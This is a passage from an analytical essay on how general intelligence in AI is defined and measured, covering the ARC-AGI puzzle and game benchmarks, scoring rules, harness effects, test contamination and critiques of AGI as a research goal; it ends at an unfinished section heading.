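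Size could have the same effect among language models as age does among people. In Burnell's 2023 data, the comprehension factor had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of a model's number of weights. If ten benchmarks each correlated with size at 0.70 and had nothing else in common, any two of them would correlate at 0.70 × 0.70, or 0.49. By the formula for the share of a single factor, size alone would then produce a "general ability" that accounts for 54 per cent of the differences in scores.

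Training data can have the same effect. Large developers train on much the same public text, so a bigger or cleaner collection is likely to help with history, law and chemistry at once. Developers also try to improve on all the same benchmarks. A company that spends more on mathematics, coding and science will raise all three scores, whether or not progress in one helps with the others. Many models on public leaderboards are variants of a few originals, so 591 models provide far fewer than 591 independent pieces of evidence.

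When *AGC-Bench* statistically removes each model's score for fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), the creativity factor still accounts for 76.8 per cent of the variance. Creativity in these models is therefore more than what that reasoning score measures. However, one reasoning score can't capture all the effects of size and training, so they could still explain the remaining factor.

The general factor also depends on which tests researchers include. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models three neuropsychological tests, including Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the test-taker works out the missing piece of a pattern. Scores on the picture version barely correlated (0.09) with the models' average on standard benchmarks, but correlated at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2 in the six models with results for both. Ten models are too few to be conclusive, but the result suggests that the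 general factor is large partly because researchers tend to test similar things.

### Performance is still not learning

Even if a single general factor fully explained the differences in models' benchmark scores, it would describe how well finished models (which Chollet calls "skill programs") perform, not how much data it took to train them.

One test that Haznitrama and colleagues used comes close to measuring speed of learning. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the player matches cards by shape, colour or number without knowing which of them counts. After five correct matches in a row, the rule changes without warning. The score for each rule is 5 divided by the number of guesses the player needed, so five guesses earn a score of 1 and ten earn 0.5. Eleven people averaged 0.78, or 0.84 when they could see a record of their earlier moves, as the models could. On the text versions, the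 best models matched or exceeded the human range.

A good score here shows that a model can quickly find out which of three or four simple rules is in force, but not that it would be quick to learn a language or a trade. Haznitrama and colleagues compared the harder text version with another test of how well models cope when the task changes, and found a correlation of only 0.24. The comparison covered ten models, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.8.

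To find out whether learning ability is one thing in machines, researchers would need to measure how quickly many systems improve on many unfamiliar tasks and see whether the same systems improve fastest each time. They would have to compare systems of similar size and training, or they could find another factor that only reflects size. Asawa and colleagues measured the right kind of quantity, the gain from memory. But as with Woodrow's students, a gain is a difference between two uncertain scores, so each system would have to repeat the tasks many times before researchers could conclude much from a low correlation between gains on different tasks.

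## Do tests of learning new tasks measure general intelligence?

The best-known tests of how systems handle unfamiliar tasks are the ARC-AGI series, which Chollet began in 2019 to accompany his definition. Nobody can compute his formula, so ranking real systems by it requires tests like these. In September 2026 a model scored 99.9 per cent on the newest one, and the foundation that runs the test said it was not claiming the model was an AGI. If it was right to withhold that claim, either the test covers only part of the definition or general intelligence involves more than learning.

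### From puzzles to games

An ARC-AGI puzzle usually consists of three to five pairs of small coloured grids. The solver works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. In one example from *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), the grids contain red line segments, and the rule is to draw a pale blue diamond around each segment, with the segment as its line of symmetry. The solver gets two attempts, and an answer with even one wrong cell scores zero. The puzzles require only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea of an object or a simple shape. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorizing old answers doesn't help.

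The first version of ARC-AGI had 1,000 puzzles and remained largely unsolved for five years. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20 per cent of the hidden puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did worse. GPT-3 scored 0 per cent, and GPT-4o scored 5 per cent in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 solved 75.7 per cent within a $10,000 limit on computing, and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computing, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice puzzles.

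Most of those puzzles took only one or two steps of reasoning, and a program with enough computing power could solve many of them by brute force. Version 2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but added rules with several steps, each depending on the one before, and rules that change with the context. A typical puzzle took a person about 300 seconds, up from 30 in the first version. The best entry in that year's contest, which limits entrants to modest hardware, solved 24.03 per cent of the puzzles.

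ARC Prize announced the results of the next contest on 4 December 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams scored above 85 per cent on version 2, and the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25 per cent. Tufa Labs won a separate track on version 3, which uses games instead of puzzles, with 72.56 per cent.

ARC Prize moved to games for two reasons. A puzzle gives the solver all the information there is, whereas people usually have to find things out. The foundation also suspected that developers' models had, by accident or design, trained on very similar puzzles. Models receive the grids as digits, and the prompt the foundation used to test Gemini 3 Deep Think didn't mention ARC-AGI or specify which digit stood for which colour. Yet the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches the code the puzzles use. *ARC-AGI-3* explains how a developer could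 go much further by having a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. A system trained this way has little left to work out on the real test. Chollet's complaint about using data to produce skill therefore applies to the test he designed to prevent it.

### Learning a game without instructions

Version 3 has 135 games, 25 of which are public. Each game is a series of levels on a 64 by 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reflexes don't help. The official prompt includes the words "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win" and instructions for replying, but no explanation of what winning involves.

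The designers wanted to test exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning with execution. Suppose a game shows a blue square, some grey cells and a hollow outline. A player explores by pressing keys to see what moves. She builds a model when she concludes that the square can't pass through grey cells, and sets a goal when she guesses that it belongs inside the outline. She then has to plan a route and change it if the square moves unexpectedly. Later levels combine what earlier ones taught, so a player who got through the first level by luck will struggle on the fourth.

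To keep the games distinct, the designers checked whether one program that played two of them could be at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate programs combined. If so, the games were probably too similar. This check is a practical use of the algorithmic complexity in Chollet's formula. The designers also ran random players for up to a million steps to find levels that someone could win by accident.

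Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize considered only games that at least two of them had completed. Those people also supply the standard for scoring. For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who finished it by the number of actions they took and uses the one in the middle, for example the third of five. A system's score on the level is then

level score = (human actions / system's actions)<sup>2</sup>

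If the human figure is 10 actions, the scores come out as follows.

| Actions the system took | Score for the level |
|---|---|
| 10 | 100% |
| 12 | 69% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 4% |
| 100 | 1% |

Squaring the ratio penalises wasted actions more heavily, so a system that takes twice as many actions as a person scores 25 per cent instead of 50. The last row wouldn't occur in official runs, because ARC Prize stops a system after about five times the human number of actions. A system can score above 100 per cent on a level by taking fewer actions than the human figure. *ARC-AGI-3* states the limit as 115 per cent, but its formula caps the ratio at 1.15 and then squares it, which gives a limit of about 132 per cent.

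Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15. A system that matches people on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and never finishes the fifth scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) / 15, or 47 per cent. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so efficient play on early levels can't make up for leaving later ones unfinished. The final score is the average over all the games.

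ARC Prize says that people can solve 100 per cent of the games, in the sense that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it, but the average person would score far less than 100. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI used ARC Prize's records to estimate that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public games. Someone who finished every level with 44 per cent more actions than the standard would get about the same score. OpenAI had an interest in a low human figure, since its model had just scored 38.3 per cent, but the estimate is plausible because the standard ignores everyone who gave up and the squaring penalises extra actions by people as heavily as those by machines. A score of 100 therefore requires playing about as efficiently as a typical successful player on every level, which few people would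 manage.

### What a count of actions leaves out

Chollet's formula divides by both the relevant knowledge a system started with and what it learned in training. ARC-AGI-3 counts only actions. Suppose two systems each finish a level in 10 actions, but one has practised on ten million invented games in the same style and the other has never seen anything like it. ARC-AGI-3 would give them the same score, while Chollet's formula would rank the system without practice far higher because it had to work out much more for itself.

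The designers tried to control prior knowledge because they couldn't measure it. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and the hidden games are deliberately harder than the public ones and work differently. This gives players roughly equal prior knowledge if developers have not prepared for the test, which outsiders can't easily check. Anyone can see the format of the public games, and *ARC-AGI-3* warns that a developer could train on many similar games.

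Actions are also an imperfect measure of experience. In Chollet's formula, a step that teaches a system nothing doesn't count as experience. In the games, every move counts, including those of a player who already knows what to do and is just walking to the exit. Suppose someone who already understands a level needs 20 actions, and the human standard is 30, so a typical player spends 10 actions finding out how the level works. A system that needs 20 actions to find out takes 40 altogether and scores 56 per cent. On a longer level that takes 290 actions with full knowledge and 300 for a typical player, a system that again needs 20 actions to find out takes 310 and scores 94 per cent. ARC Prize has estimates of how few actions each level needs once a player understands it, so it could subtract them and come closer to measuring learning alone. But those estimates are rough, and subtracting them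 would make the score harder to explain.

The designers also meant the move count to stand in for time and computing, but it does so only loosely because it doesn't include reasoning between moves. The count is still useful because it penalizes systems that try everything and applies in the same way to people and machines. Nobody has a comparable unit for the prior knowledge of a person or a language model.

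### Astra's two scores

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent. By July GPT-5.6 Sol held the record at 7.8 per cent, and Claude Opus 5 then raised it to 30.2 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In September ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the 55 games it reserves for commercial models, using two harnesses.

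The *standard harness*, which is the same for every developer's model, lets a model carry forward the notes it writes but not the private reasoning behind its moves. The *Provider Adapter* uses the developer's own memory features to keep the model's reasoning from one request to the next and to condense a conversation that has grown too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results and costs at different levels of reasoning effort.

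| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |

Runs with more reasoning cost less because Astra finished the games in fewer actions and so made fewer requests. In this one respect, the number of actions did reflect the amount of computing used. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize observed that Astra turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state of play.

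Astra is more efficient than people in the number of actions it takes, but less efficient in money, by an amount that depends on which human costs are counted. The 99.9 per cent run cost about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each one solved, which comes to between $13 and $21 a game. Compared with those payments, Astra is perhaps 20 times less efficient. ARC Prize also calculates that the energy a human brain uses on one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent at household electricity prices. If that energy is the only human cost counted, Astra is several hundred thousand times less efficient.

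A system could get a standard score of 62.7 per cent by finishing every level with 26 per cent more actions than the human standard, or by playing most games perfectly and failing the rest. Someone choosing a system to rely on would care a great deal which had happened, but couldn't tell from the score.

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the Provider Adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to none. She also traces a misleading comparison that spread quickly after the launch and that her own publication made too. Astra's 99.9 per cent was compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, but Sol had used the standard harness, so its score should have been compared with the 62.7 per cent Astra scored with that harness.

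By November several models were close to the maximum. The table combines figures from ARC Prize's *Results* with the standard-harness scores that Faisal reports.

| Model | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3, as listed | Version 3, standard harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5% | 91.3% | 97.5% | 49.8% |

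GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest listed score, but Fable 5.2 is 11 points ahead when both use the standard harness. Gemini 4 Argon nearly matches Fable in one column and trails it by 31 points in the other.

### Who does the remembering?

The gap first became obvious in July 2026, when OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, could barely play simple games. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Once the record of a game exceeded 175,000 characters, it also dropped the oldest part. Sol had its recent moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again at every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the oldest text instead of dropping it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote a sixth as much.

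A person playing a game under Sol's original conditions would forget, after each move, everything she had been thinking. Few people would regard that as a fair test of how fast she learns. It does test whether she can tell what will matter later and write it down, which is useful to know about a system that has to work for weeks. But Chollet's definition compares machines with people, and people keep their thoughts from one move to the next, so the Provider Adapter is closer to human conditions. Extra reasoning helped Astra a lot with the standard harness and hardly at all with the Provider Adapter, perhaps because much of it went into recovering what the standard harness had discarded.

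The objection to the Provider Adapter is that each developer supplies a different one, so the scores aren't directly comparable. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes Chollet's answer. He rejects harnesses that are built for the test or contain knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that any customer can use. He concedes that this creates "a potential parity issue" but thinks it is tolerable if everyone reports their settings and costs. In April, ARC Prize had planned to report official scores without any harness, reasoning that a future AGI wouldn't need such help. It now publishes both results, clearly labelled, and its testing policy describes them as answers to different questions.

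Chollet's line is sensible but hard to draw in practice. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan their moves. This is a good way to investigate almost anything, and it contains no answers to particular games. But they built it for this test. They also used a stronger set-up to replay any game that scored below 80 and kept the better score, which a person meeting a game for the first time can't do. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the same public games rose from 13.3 to 85.1 per cent with a general framework for building agents and a 50-line "skill".

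ARC Prize doesn't accept scores on the public games as evidence of progress, since developers can study those games. To show the problem, it released a program that scores 100 per cent by replaying human moves. It also argues that special harnesses don't carry over to new games. It had researchers build harnesses around three games and then tried them on others. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 per cent on one game and left it at 0 on another. But the researchers hadn't designed the harness around either game, so it did carry over to the first. The evidence suggests that such harnesses help with some new games and not others, which is also true of most things people learn.

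Papers also disagree about whether the form of the input limits models' results. People see a picture, while a model using the official harness gets a list of 4,096 numbers. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, not planning, governs results on ARC-AGI-3. *ARC-AGI-3* denies that perception is the limiting factor, because a model using the Duke harness got the same numbers and still played one game nearly perfectly. That shows that a model can cope with the numbers when it has help in processing them, but the numbers could still hinder a model without that help. A model that fails because it can't see that two shapes match may have nothing wrong with its ability to learn.

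### Right answers from the wrong rule

A test has *construct validity* if it measures the quality that people use it to measure. One threat to the puzzles' validity is that a solver can reach the right answer by a rule the designer didn't intend. If the intended rule is to keep the largest shape, and the largest shape in every example happens to be red, a solver that keeps red shapes will look as if it understands size.

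In 2025 Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute tested models on ConceptARC, a set of puzzles in the same format as ARC but simpler, and asked them to state their rules as well as give their answers. When the puzzles came as text, the best models were as accurate as people, but their rules captured the intended idea much less often and relied more on surface features. When the puzzles came as pictures, accuracy fell sharply, although models often stated a correct rule and then failed to apply it. Accuracy alone therefore overstated the models' ability to abstract from text and understated their ability to abstract from pictures.

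This is good evidence against treating a correct grid as proof of understanding. It is weaker evidence about learning ability, because the rule in a model's explanation may not be the one it used, and because a puzzle with two examples often fits several reasonable rules. Those models are also well out of date. The games are better protected against wrong rules than the puzzles are, since a wrong rule will usually fail on the next level and the player will lose points while looking for another. But a shortcut that works on every level of a game would still go unnoticed.

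### Aptitude for one kind of puzzle

Aguilera Briones worries that tests of this kind measure a knack for abstract puzzles. The best evidence for this comes from very small programs that can do nothing else. Vahdati and colleagues describe the Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million weights and solved 45 per cent of version 1, and CompressARC, which has 76,000 weights and solved between 20 and 34 per cent. In the 2026 contest, a model with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69 per cent on the public leaderboard for version 2. Reflection's general model, Beam 1.0, is listed at 23.5 per cent on that version. The two scores probably come from different sets of puzzles, but the contest model, unlike Beam, would not be expected to do other tasks such as drafting a letter.

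Vahdati and colleagues draw the opposite lesson. They think the small programs support Chollet, because the programs show that learning efficiently doesn't require enormous scale. Both readings can be correct. A program that learns a puzzle's rule from a few examples, with almost no stored knowledge, is an efficient learner of such puzzles. But Chollet's formula averages over a range of tasks, and this program handles only one format, so its score is no evidence of generality.

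Larger models show a similar pattern across the three versions. In ARC Prize's list, Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5 per cent on version 1 and 81.7 on version 2, but 2.55 on version 3. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 94.5, 78.1 and 5.8. The games in version 3 probably require abilities that the puzzles in the first two versions don't, such as keeping track of a long history and deciding what to try next, and high puzzle scores were weak evidence of those abilities. If all three versions measured one ability with rising difficulty, such a steep fall from the second to the third would be surprising, though not impossible.

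A drop in scores between versions of a test can also lead people to underestimate AI systems. Vahdati and colleagues reported in early 2026 that every type of system did two to three times worse on version 2 than on version 1, and concluded that AI systems are fundamentally limited in how they combine rules. By November, the gap between the two versions was 3 to 7 percentage points for the leading models.

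This narrowness matters less if systems that learn grid games quickly also learn languages and trades quickly. There is little evidence on whether machines do, so a high score on ARC-AGI-3 is evidence that a system can learn unfamiliar, rule-governed games, but only weak evidence that it can learn "any skill a human can".

### What it took to win

A successful contest entry also has many parts. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22 per cent on the contest's public leaderboard for version 2 and 75.56 on the one for version 3. In the games, its agents try short bursts of actions and save confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs in files. During play they learn only through those files and the text in their context windows, not through training on the test games. Frieder concludes that there is "no silver bullet",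 because the result came from many complementary design and training choices. This is one team's judgement of its own system, not a finding of the contest as a whole.

Some of those choices have little to do with learning in Chollet's sense. The entry had nine hours and one graphics processor for all the games, so the team compressed parts of the model to three bits per number and added a small helper model to make it write faster. A faster system gets through more games before time runs out, so its contest score partly measures software engineering. One submission on each track also used weights trained by reinforcement learning. In the games, these replaced the earlier weights after six hours. ARC Prize tries to exclude this kind of preparation from its official leaderboard for commercial models, which is meant to show how a system handles a test it wasn't built for.

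Frieder's result is compatible with a single-capacity definition. Learning efficiency could be one quantity with many causes, just as a car's top speed depends on its engine, tyres, gearbox and shape. But the result undermines the hope that defining intelligence by learning would lead researchers to a single mechanism, as an exact definition of temperature helped lead physicists to the motion of molecules.

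### A test of what is still missing

ARC Prize responds to most of these criticisms by saying that it never offered the tests as proof of AGI. Each version measures what the foundation calls the "residual gap" between AI and people, and when one gap closes, the foundation looks for another. In its article on Astra, ARC Prize says it made clear when it launched version 3 that a perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI. It also lists limits of the test, whose games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of what people deal with.

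On this view the tests, like an incomplete list of abilities, can rule a system out but can't show that it is an AGI. The reply is consistent, and it answers the charge of moving the goalposts, since the foundation announced in advance that it would move them. However, *ARC-AGI-3* also says that the official leaderboard should help the public sense "how close frontier models are to human-level general intelligence". Measuring closeness requires a scale, and a series of gaps doesn't provide one, because a system that has closed three gaps might have one left or a hundred. The leading score rose from 0.5 to 99.9 per cent in less than six months, partly through a change of harness, but those figures don't show how much of the distance to AGI the models had covered.

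The next version may make the definition harder to defend. According to Faisal, ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 and focus it on the "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas instead of known ones. Chollet could treat invention as one more skill that people acquire, in which case a system that can't invent has failed to learn something people can. But most people who learn a subject quickly never add an idea to it, and some who add a great deal learned it slowly. If machines come to learn as efficiently as people but still invent badly, ARC Prize will have to decide whether invention is part of learning or a separate ability missing from its definition.

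## How a chosen definition steers research

A definition of intelligence can influence research by persuading people to work on one problem instead of another. This is hard to show, because researchers also tend to favour definitions that suit work they already believe in. The best evidence is researchers' own accounts of why they chose a project. Dates also help, since a definition can't have caused work that began before it.

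### From Chollet's formula to a contest

Chollet thought his formula should encourage research on program synthesis, in which a computer writes a program from examples of what the program should do. The formula measures the intelligence only of the system that produces a skill program, so he wanted researchers to concentrate on that system. He also recommended giving systems the basic knowledge that people have, such as the idea of an object, because comparisons with people depend on what each side starts with. He wanted more work on curricula (the choice and order of training material) as well. A better curriculum lets the same system learn more from less material, which raises its score.

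The formula doesn't require program synthesis. A neural network that became skilled from little knowledge and experience would score just as well. Chollet already favoured program synthesis before he had the formula, which gave him a new argument for it. In a 2017 essay, *The future of deep learning*, he predicted that AI models would become more like ordinary computer programs.

Chollet's definition influenced other people more through the puzzles and the prize money. In 2024 the first ARC Prize contest offered $600,000 for a score above 85 per cent, and over 1,430 teams entered, according to Vahdati and colleagues. The next year's contest also received 90 papers, up from 47. Chollet and Knoop have since founded Ndea, a company working on program synthesis guided by neural networks, which suggest the programs most worth trying. Chollet is following his own advice there, so the company isn't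 evidence that his definition has persuaded anyone else.

Case and Danger provide better evidence of that in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. Their system searches for short programs that reproduce the example grids, with help from pattern-matchers based on the core knowledge that ARC assumes. It has no neural network, and it solved 13.33 per cent of the public version 2 puzzles for about a three-hundredth of a cent each. The method also recovered differential equations from noisy measurements, so it has some use beyond the puzzles.

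### Adjusting a model on the task at hand

The winning scores in 2024 and 2025 came from *test-time training*, a method Chollet had not recommended. It adjusts a model's weights on a new task just before the model answers. Suppose a puzzle has three example pairs. The software hides the answer to each pair in turn and has the model predict it from the other two, which gives three practice puzzles. Rotating and mirroring the grids produces eight versions of each, or 24 in total, and swapping colours produces many more. The model trains briefly on these and then answers the real question.

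The method suits ARC because every puzzle has its own rule. In 2024 a team called the ARChitects used it to reach 53.5 per cent on version 1, the best open-source result. NVARC, which won in 2025, built on their entry.

Yu Sun and colleagues proposed test-time training in September 2019, two months before Chollet published his definition, to help image-recognition systems cope with blurred or noisy photographs. The contest later gave teams a reason to develop the method for reasoning problems, and its open-source rules let them improve on each other's work. Some researchers then dropped the earlier training altogether. CompressARC, one of the very small programs that did well on version 1, starts from random weights on every puzzle. According to *ARC Prize 2025*, it spends about 20 minutes on one graphics card looking for the shortest description of the puzzle.

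By 2026 program synthesis was prominent again, but largely for commercial reasons. In Frieder's entry, independent agents write and test programs for each version 2 puzzle, and another agent inspects and revises their answers. This looks much like what Chollet recommended, but the agents are a general language model running on Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents. Companies build coding agents because programmers pay for them, and would have done so without ARC.

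### World models and LeCun's company

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that defining intelligence by adaptation points towards self-supervised learning and world models. In self-supervised learning, a system learns to predict hidden parts of its data, so nobody has to label the data. This gives it general knowledge it can use on new tasks. A world model predicts the results of an action, which lets a system plan by trying out actions in simulation. Goldfeder and colleagues want the world model to predict a compact summary of a scene instead of every pixel. For a ball rolling across a lawn, the summary might include the ball's position and speed but not the blades of grass.

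Yann LeCun, one of the four who proposed the definition, set out this programme in a 2022 paper. In November 2025 he announced that he was leaving Meta to start a company, Advanced Machine Intelligence, that would continue the work. The definition appeared in 2026, so it can't be the reason for the research, though it may help the company explain its work or recruit.

The argument from adaptation to this research programme is also incomplete. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that developers train language models by self-supervised learning too, so that method gives no reason to prefer LeCun's approach to the dominant one. They need a separate argument against language models, and the one they give is that errors build up as a model predicts one piece of text after another. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of an error that the model can't undo, a 100-step answer has a 37 per cent chance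 of being right and a 1,000-step answer has a 0.004 per cent chance.

That calculation is much too pessimistic if models can notice and correct their mistakes. *ARC Prize 2025* quotes reasoning in which models stop, doubt an answer and recheck it. Language models have also come close to perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3, whose games take long sequences of moves. World models may still be a faster way to adapt, but Goldfeder and colleagues offer no test that would show it. They say their definition "doesn't dictate a specific architecture", and without a test it gives outside researchers little to work towards.

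### A target that small teams can afford

ARC gives outsiders a goal they can work on, and some researchers say they chose it for this reason. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes training a small model from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card. He considers learning from few examples the most important problem in AI, and picked ARC partly because it was "accessible to even poor AI researchers". Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau won the $50,000 first prize for papers in 2025 with a single-author paper on the Tiny Recursive Model. Neither could have measured progress towards OpenAI's definition at home, since it covers most paid human work.

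A score also lets people see whether an approach is making progress. In Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, the computer scientist Arseny Moskvichev complains that AGI is so poorly defined that there is no roadmap for reaching it and no reliable way to identify it. According to the article, OpenAI and other companies use ARC results to help guide how they develop their models. Four leading laboratories included ARC scores in their published descriptions of models in 2025. Publishing a score is weaker evidence of influence than Vakde's account, because a company may be advertising a result it would have achieved anyway.

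### When a measure becomes a target

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once a government relies on them to control the economy. *Goodhart's law* now refers to the broader claim that a measure stops measuring well once it becomes a target. Chollet similarly warned in 2019 that people who optimize for one metric often take shortcuts with everything it leaves out. He gave the example of contests on the website Kaggle, where the winning models were often too specialized to use on the real problem.

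ARC is open to such shortcuts because the contest counts correct answers within a computing limit, without adjusting for prior knowledge or experience. A team can therefore raise its score by methods that Chollet's formula would penalize. The 2025 winners did so openly. According to Vahdati and colleagues, they needed hundreds of thousands of synthetic examples to reach 24 per cent on version 2. The rules allowed this, but it is what Chollet called buying skill with data.

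The company Poetiq tuned software to the puzzles instead. Its solver has a language model write a program for each puzzle, run it, fix the errors and combine the results of several attempts. With Gemini 3 Pro, this raised the score on version 2 from 31 to 54 per cent and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. According to The Decoder, an observer objected that the method might not transfer to real applications, and Poetiq replied that the solver was specialized but the larger system behind it was meant for general use.

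The evidence on the commercial models is less clear. Gemini 3 Deep Think's use of ARC's colour code suggests that it had trained on plenty of ARC material, but ARC Prize (2025) could not tell whether such training was deliberate or how much it helped. Training on the public puzzles alone can raise a model's score on the hidden ones if the two sets are very similar.

A sudden rise in scores is not always an example of Goodhart's law. OpenAI tripled its result on ARC-AGI-3 by letting its model keep its reasoning between moves, which changed the conditions of the test without training the model for the test.

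ARC Prize's remedy is to keep replacing the test as AI improves. Each new test works for a while because developers can't prepare as well for a format they haven't seen. Replacing the test also gives the foundation considerable influence over research, since many teams will work on whatever it tests next.

### The case against AGI as the field's goal

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, doubt that ARC's benefits outweigh this chase for high scores, which media attention intensifies. They see the chase as part of a larger mistake and name six problems they think talk of AGI makes worse.

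| Problem | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Illusion of consensus | People use the same word and assume they have the same goal |
| Supercharging bad science | Vague concepts lead to claims that no experiment could refute |
| Presuming value-neutrality | Researchers present political and ethical choices as purely technical |
| Goal lottery | Money, fashion or luck determines which goals researchers adopt |
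| Generality debt | Researchers promise a general tool and put off deciding what it should do |
| Normalized exclusion | Researchers leave out other disciplines and the people their work affects |

An exact definition helps with some of these problems. Anyone who applies Chollet's formula has to state which tasks count and by how much, which makes it harder to assume agreement or hide a value judgement. But an exact definition doesn't prevent the goal lottery, and a large prize for one kind of puzzle may make it worse.

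Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would replace AGI with many specific goals, chosen with the help of more disciplines and communities. They also suggest spreading computing power more evenly among different approaches. As a warning, they recall that the AI industry once invested heavily in expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules, while most researchers neglected the neural networks that later succeeded. Chollet's definition could have led to a similar mistake. GPT-3 scored zero on his first puzzles, so researchers guided only by this test might have given up on language models, which now solve nearly all of those puzzles.

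They also consider the reply that AGI only needs a better definition. They admit that they can't rule it out, but they reject it because people mostly want AGI as a goal to give the field a single vision, which conflicts with having many goals. They add that the words "intelligence" and "generality" encourage exaggerated hopes and fears however carefully researchers define them, which is plausible, though they don't test it. If the field must have one overall goal, they would choose supporting and benefiting human beings. This goal is no more exact than AGI, but they can answer that researchers have established ways to find out whether a particular tool helps its users.

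Hanna and Bender (2025) go further in *The Myth of AGI*, arguing that the term is vague because vagueness helps technology executives attract billions in investment and public money while avoiding accountability. Their best example is a leaked agreement in which OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI by whether a system could generate $100 billion in profit, a definition that has little to do with the one in OpenAI's charter. They also say that promises of AGI helped motivate a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the House of Representatives passed in 2025 and the Senate later removed.

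Part of their case is out of date, because they described chatbots as good only at predicting words, and the models behind chatbots now learn unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people. The charge about motives doesn't depend on that description, and it can apply to an exact definition too. Chollet and Knoop run both a foundation that tests for AGI and a company trying to build it, so they have a financial interest in persuading people that current methods are not enough, just as OpenAI has an interest in persuading people that they are. This is a reason to check Chollet and Knoop's arguments carefully, but it doesn't make the arguments wrong.

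### Can a goal guide research before it is exact?

Defenders of AGI as a goal can reply that research often begins with a vague aim. Doctors set out to cure cancer long before they knew how many diseases the word covered. The aim brought in money and scientists, although many of the treatments came from work on particular cancers. Chollet makes the related point that a clear long-term target helps researchers notice promising ideas that have no immediate use.

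ARC supports both sides of this dispute. Chollet wanted to understand general intelligence, so he wrote a formula that can't be computed and then designed a set of puzzles that anyone can try. He wouldn't have designed the puzzles without that goal, but the teams that improved test-time training didn't need to agree with him about intelligence, because the puzzles gave them a specific problem to solve.

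Many researchers seem to want priorities other than AGI. Tech Policy Press reports that in a poll by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 77 per cent of respondents preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit to pursuing AGI directly. But they were weighing AGI against safety and usefulness, so their answers don't show that they thought the goal too vague to guide research.

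Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that strong agreement on a goal may be crucial in some cases, such as collective action on climate change. Countries can agree to cut emissions and then measure whether they have done so. Researchers who all say they are working towards AGI have no comparable quantity to measure unless they first agree on what AGI is.

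## How the definition changes claims that AGI has arrived and forecasts of when it will

Nobody can check a claim that AGI has arrived unless the people making it explain what they mean by AGI. Researchers who say they are working towards AGI have much the same problem. In September 2026, senior executives at two companies announced that AGI had arrived, both referring to the same model, GPT-6 Astra.

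### Two announcements and no test

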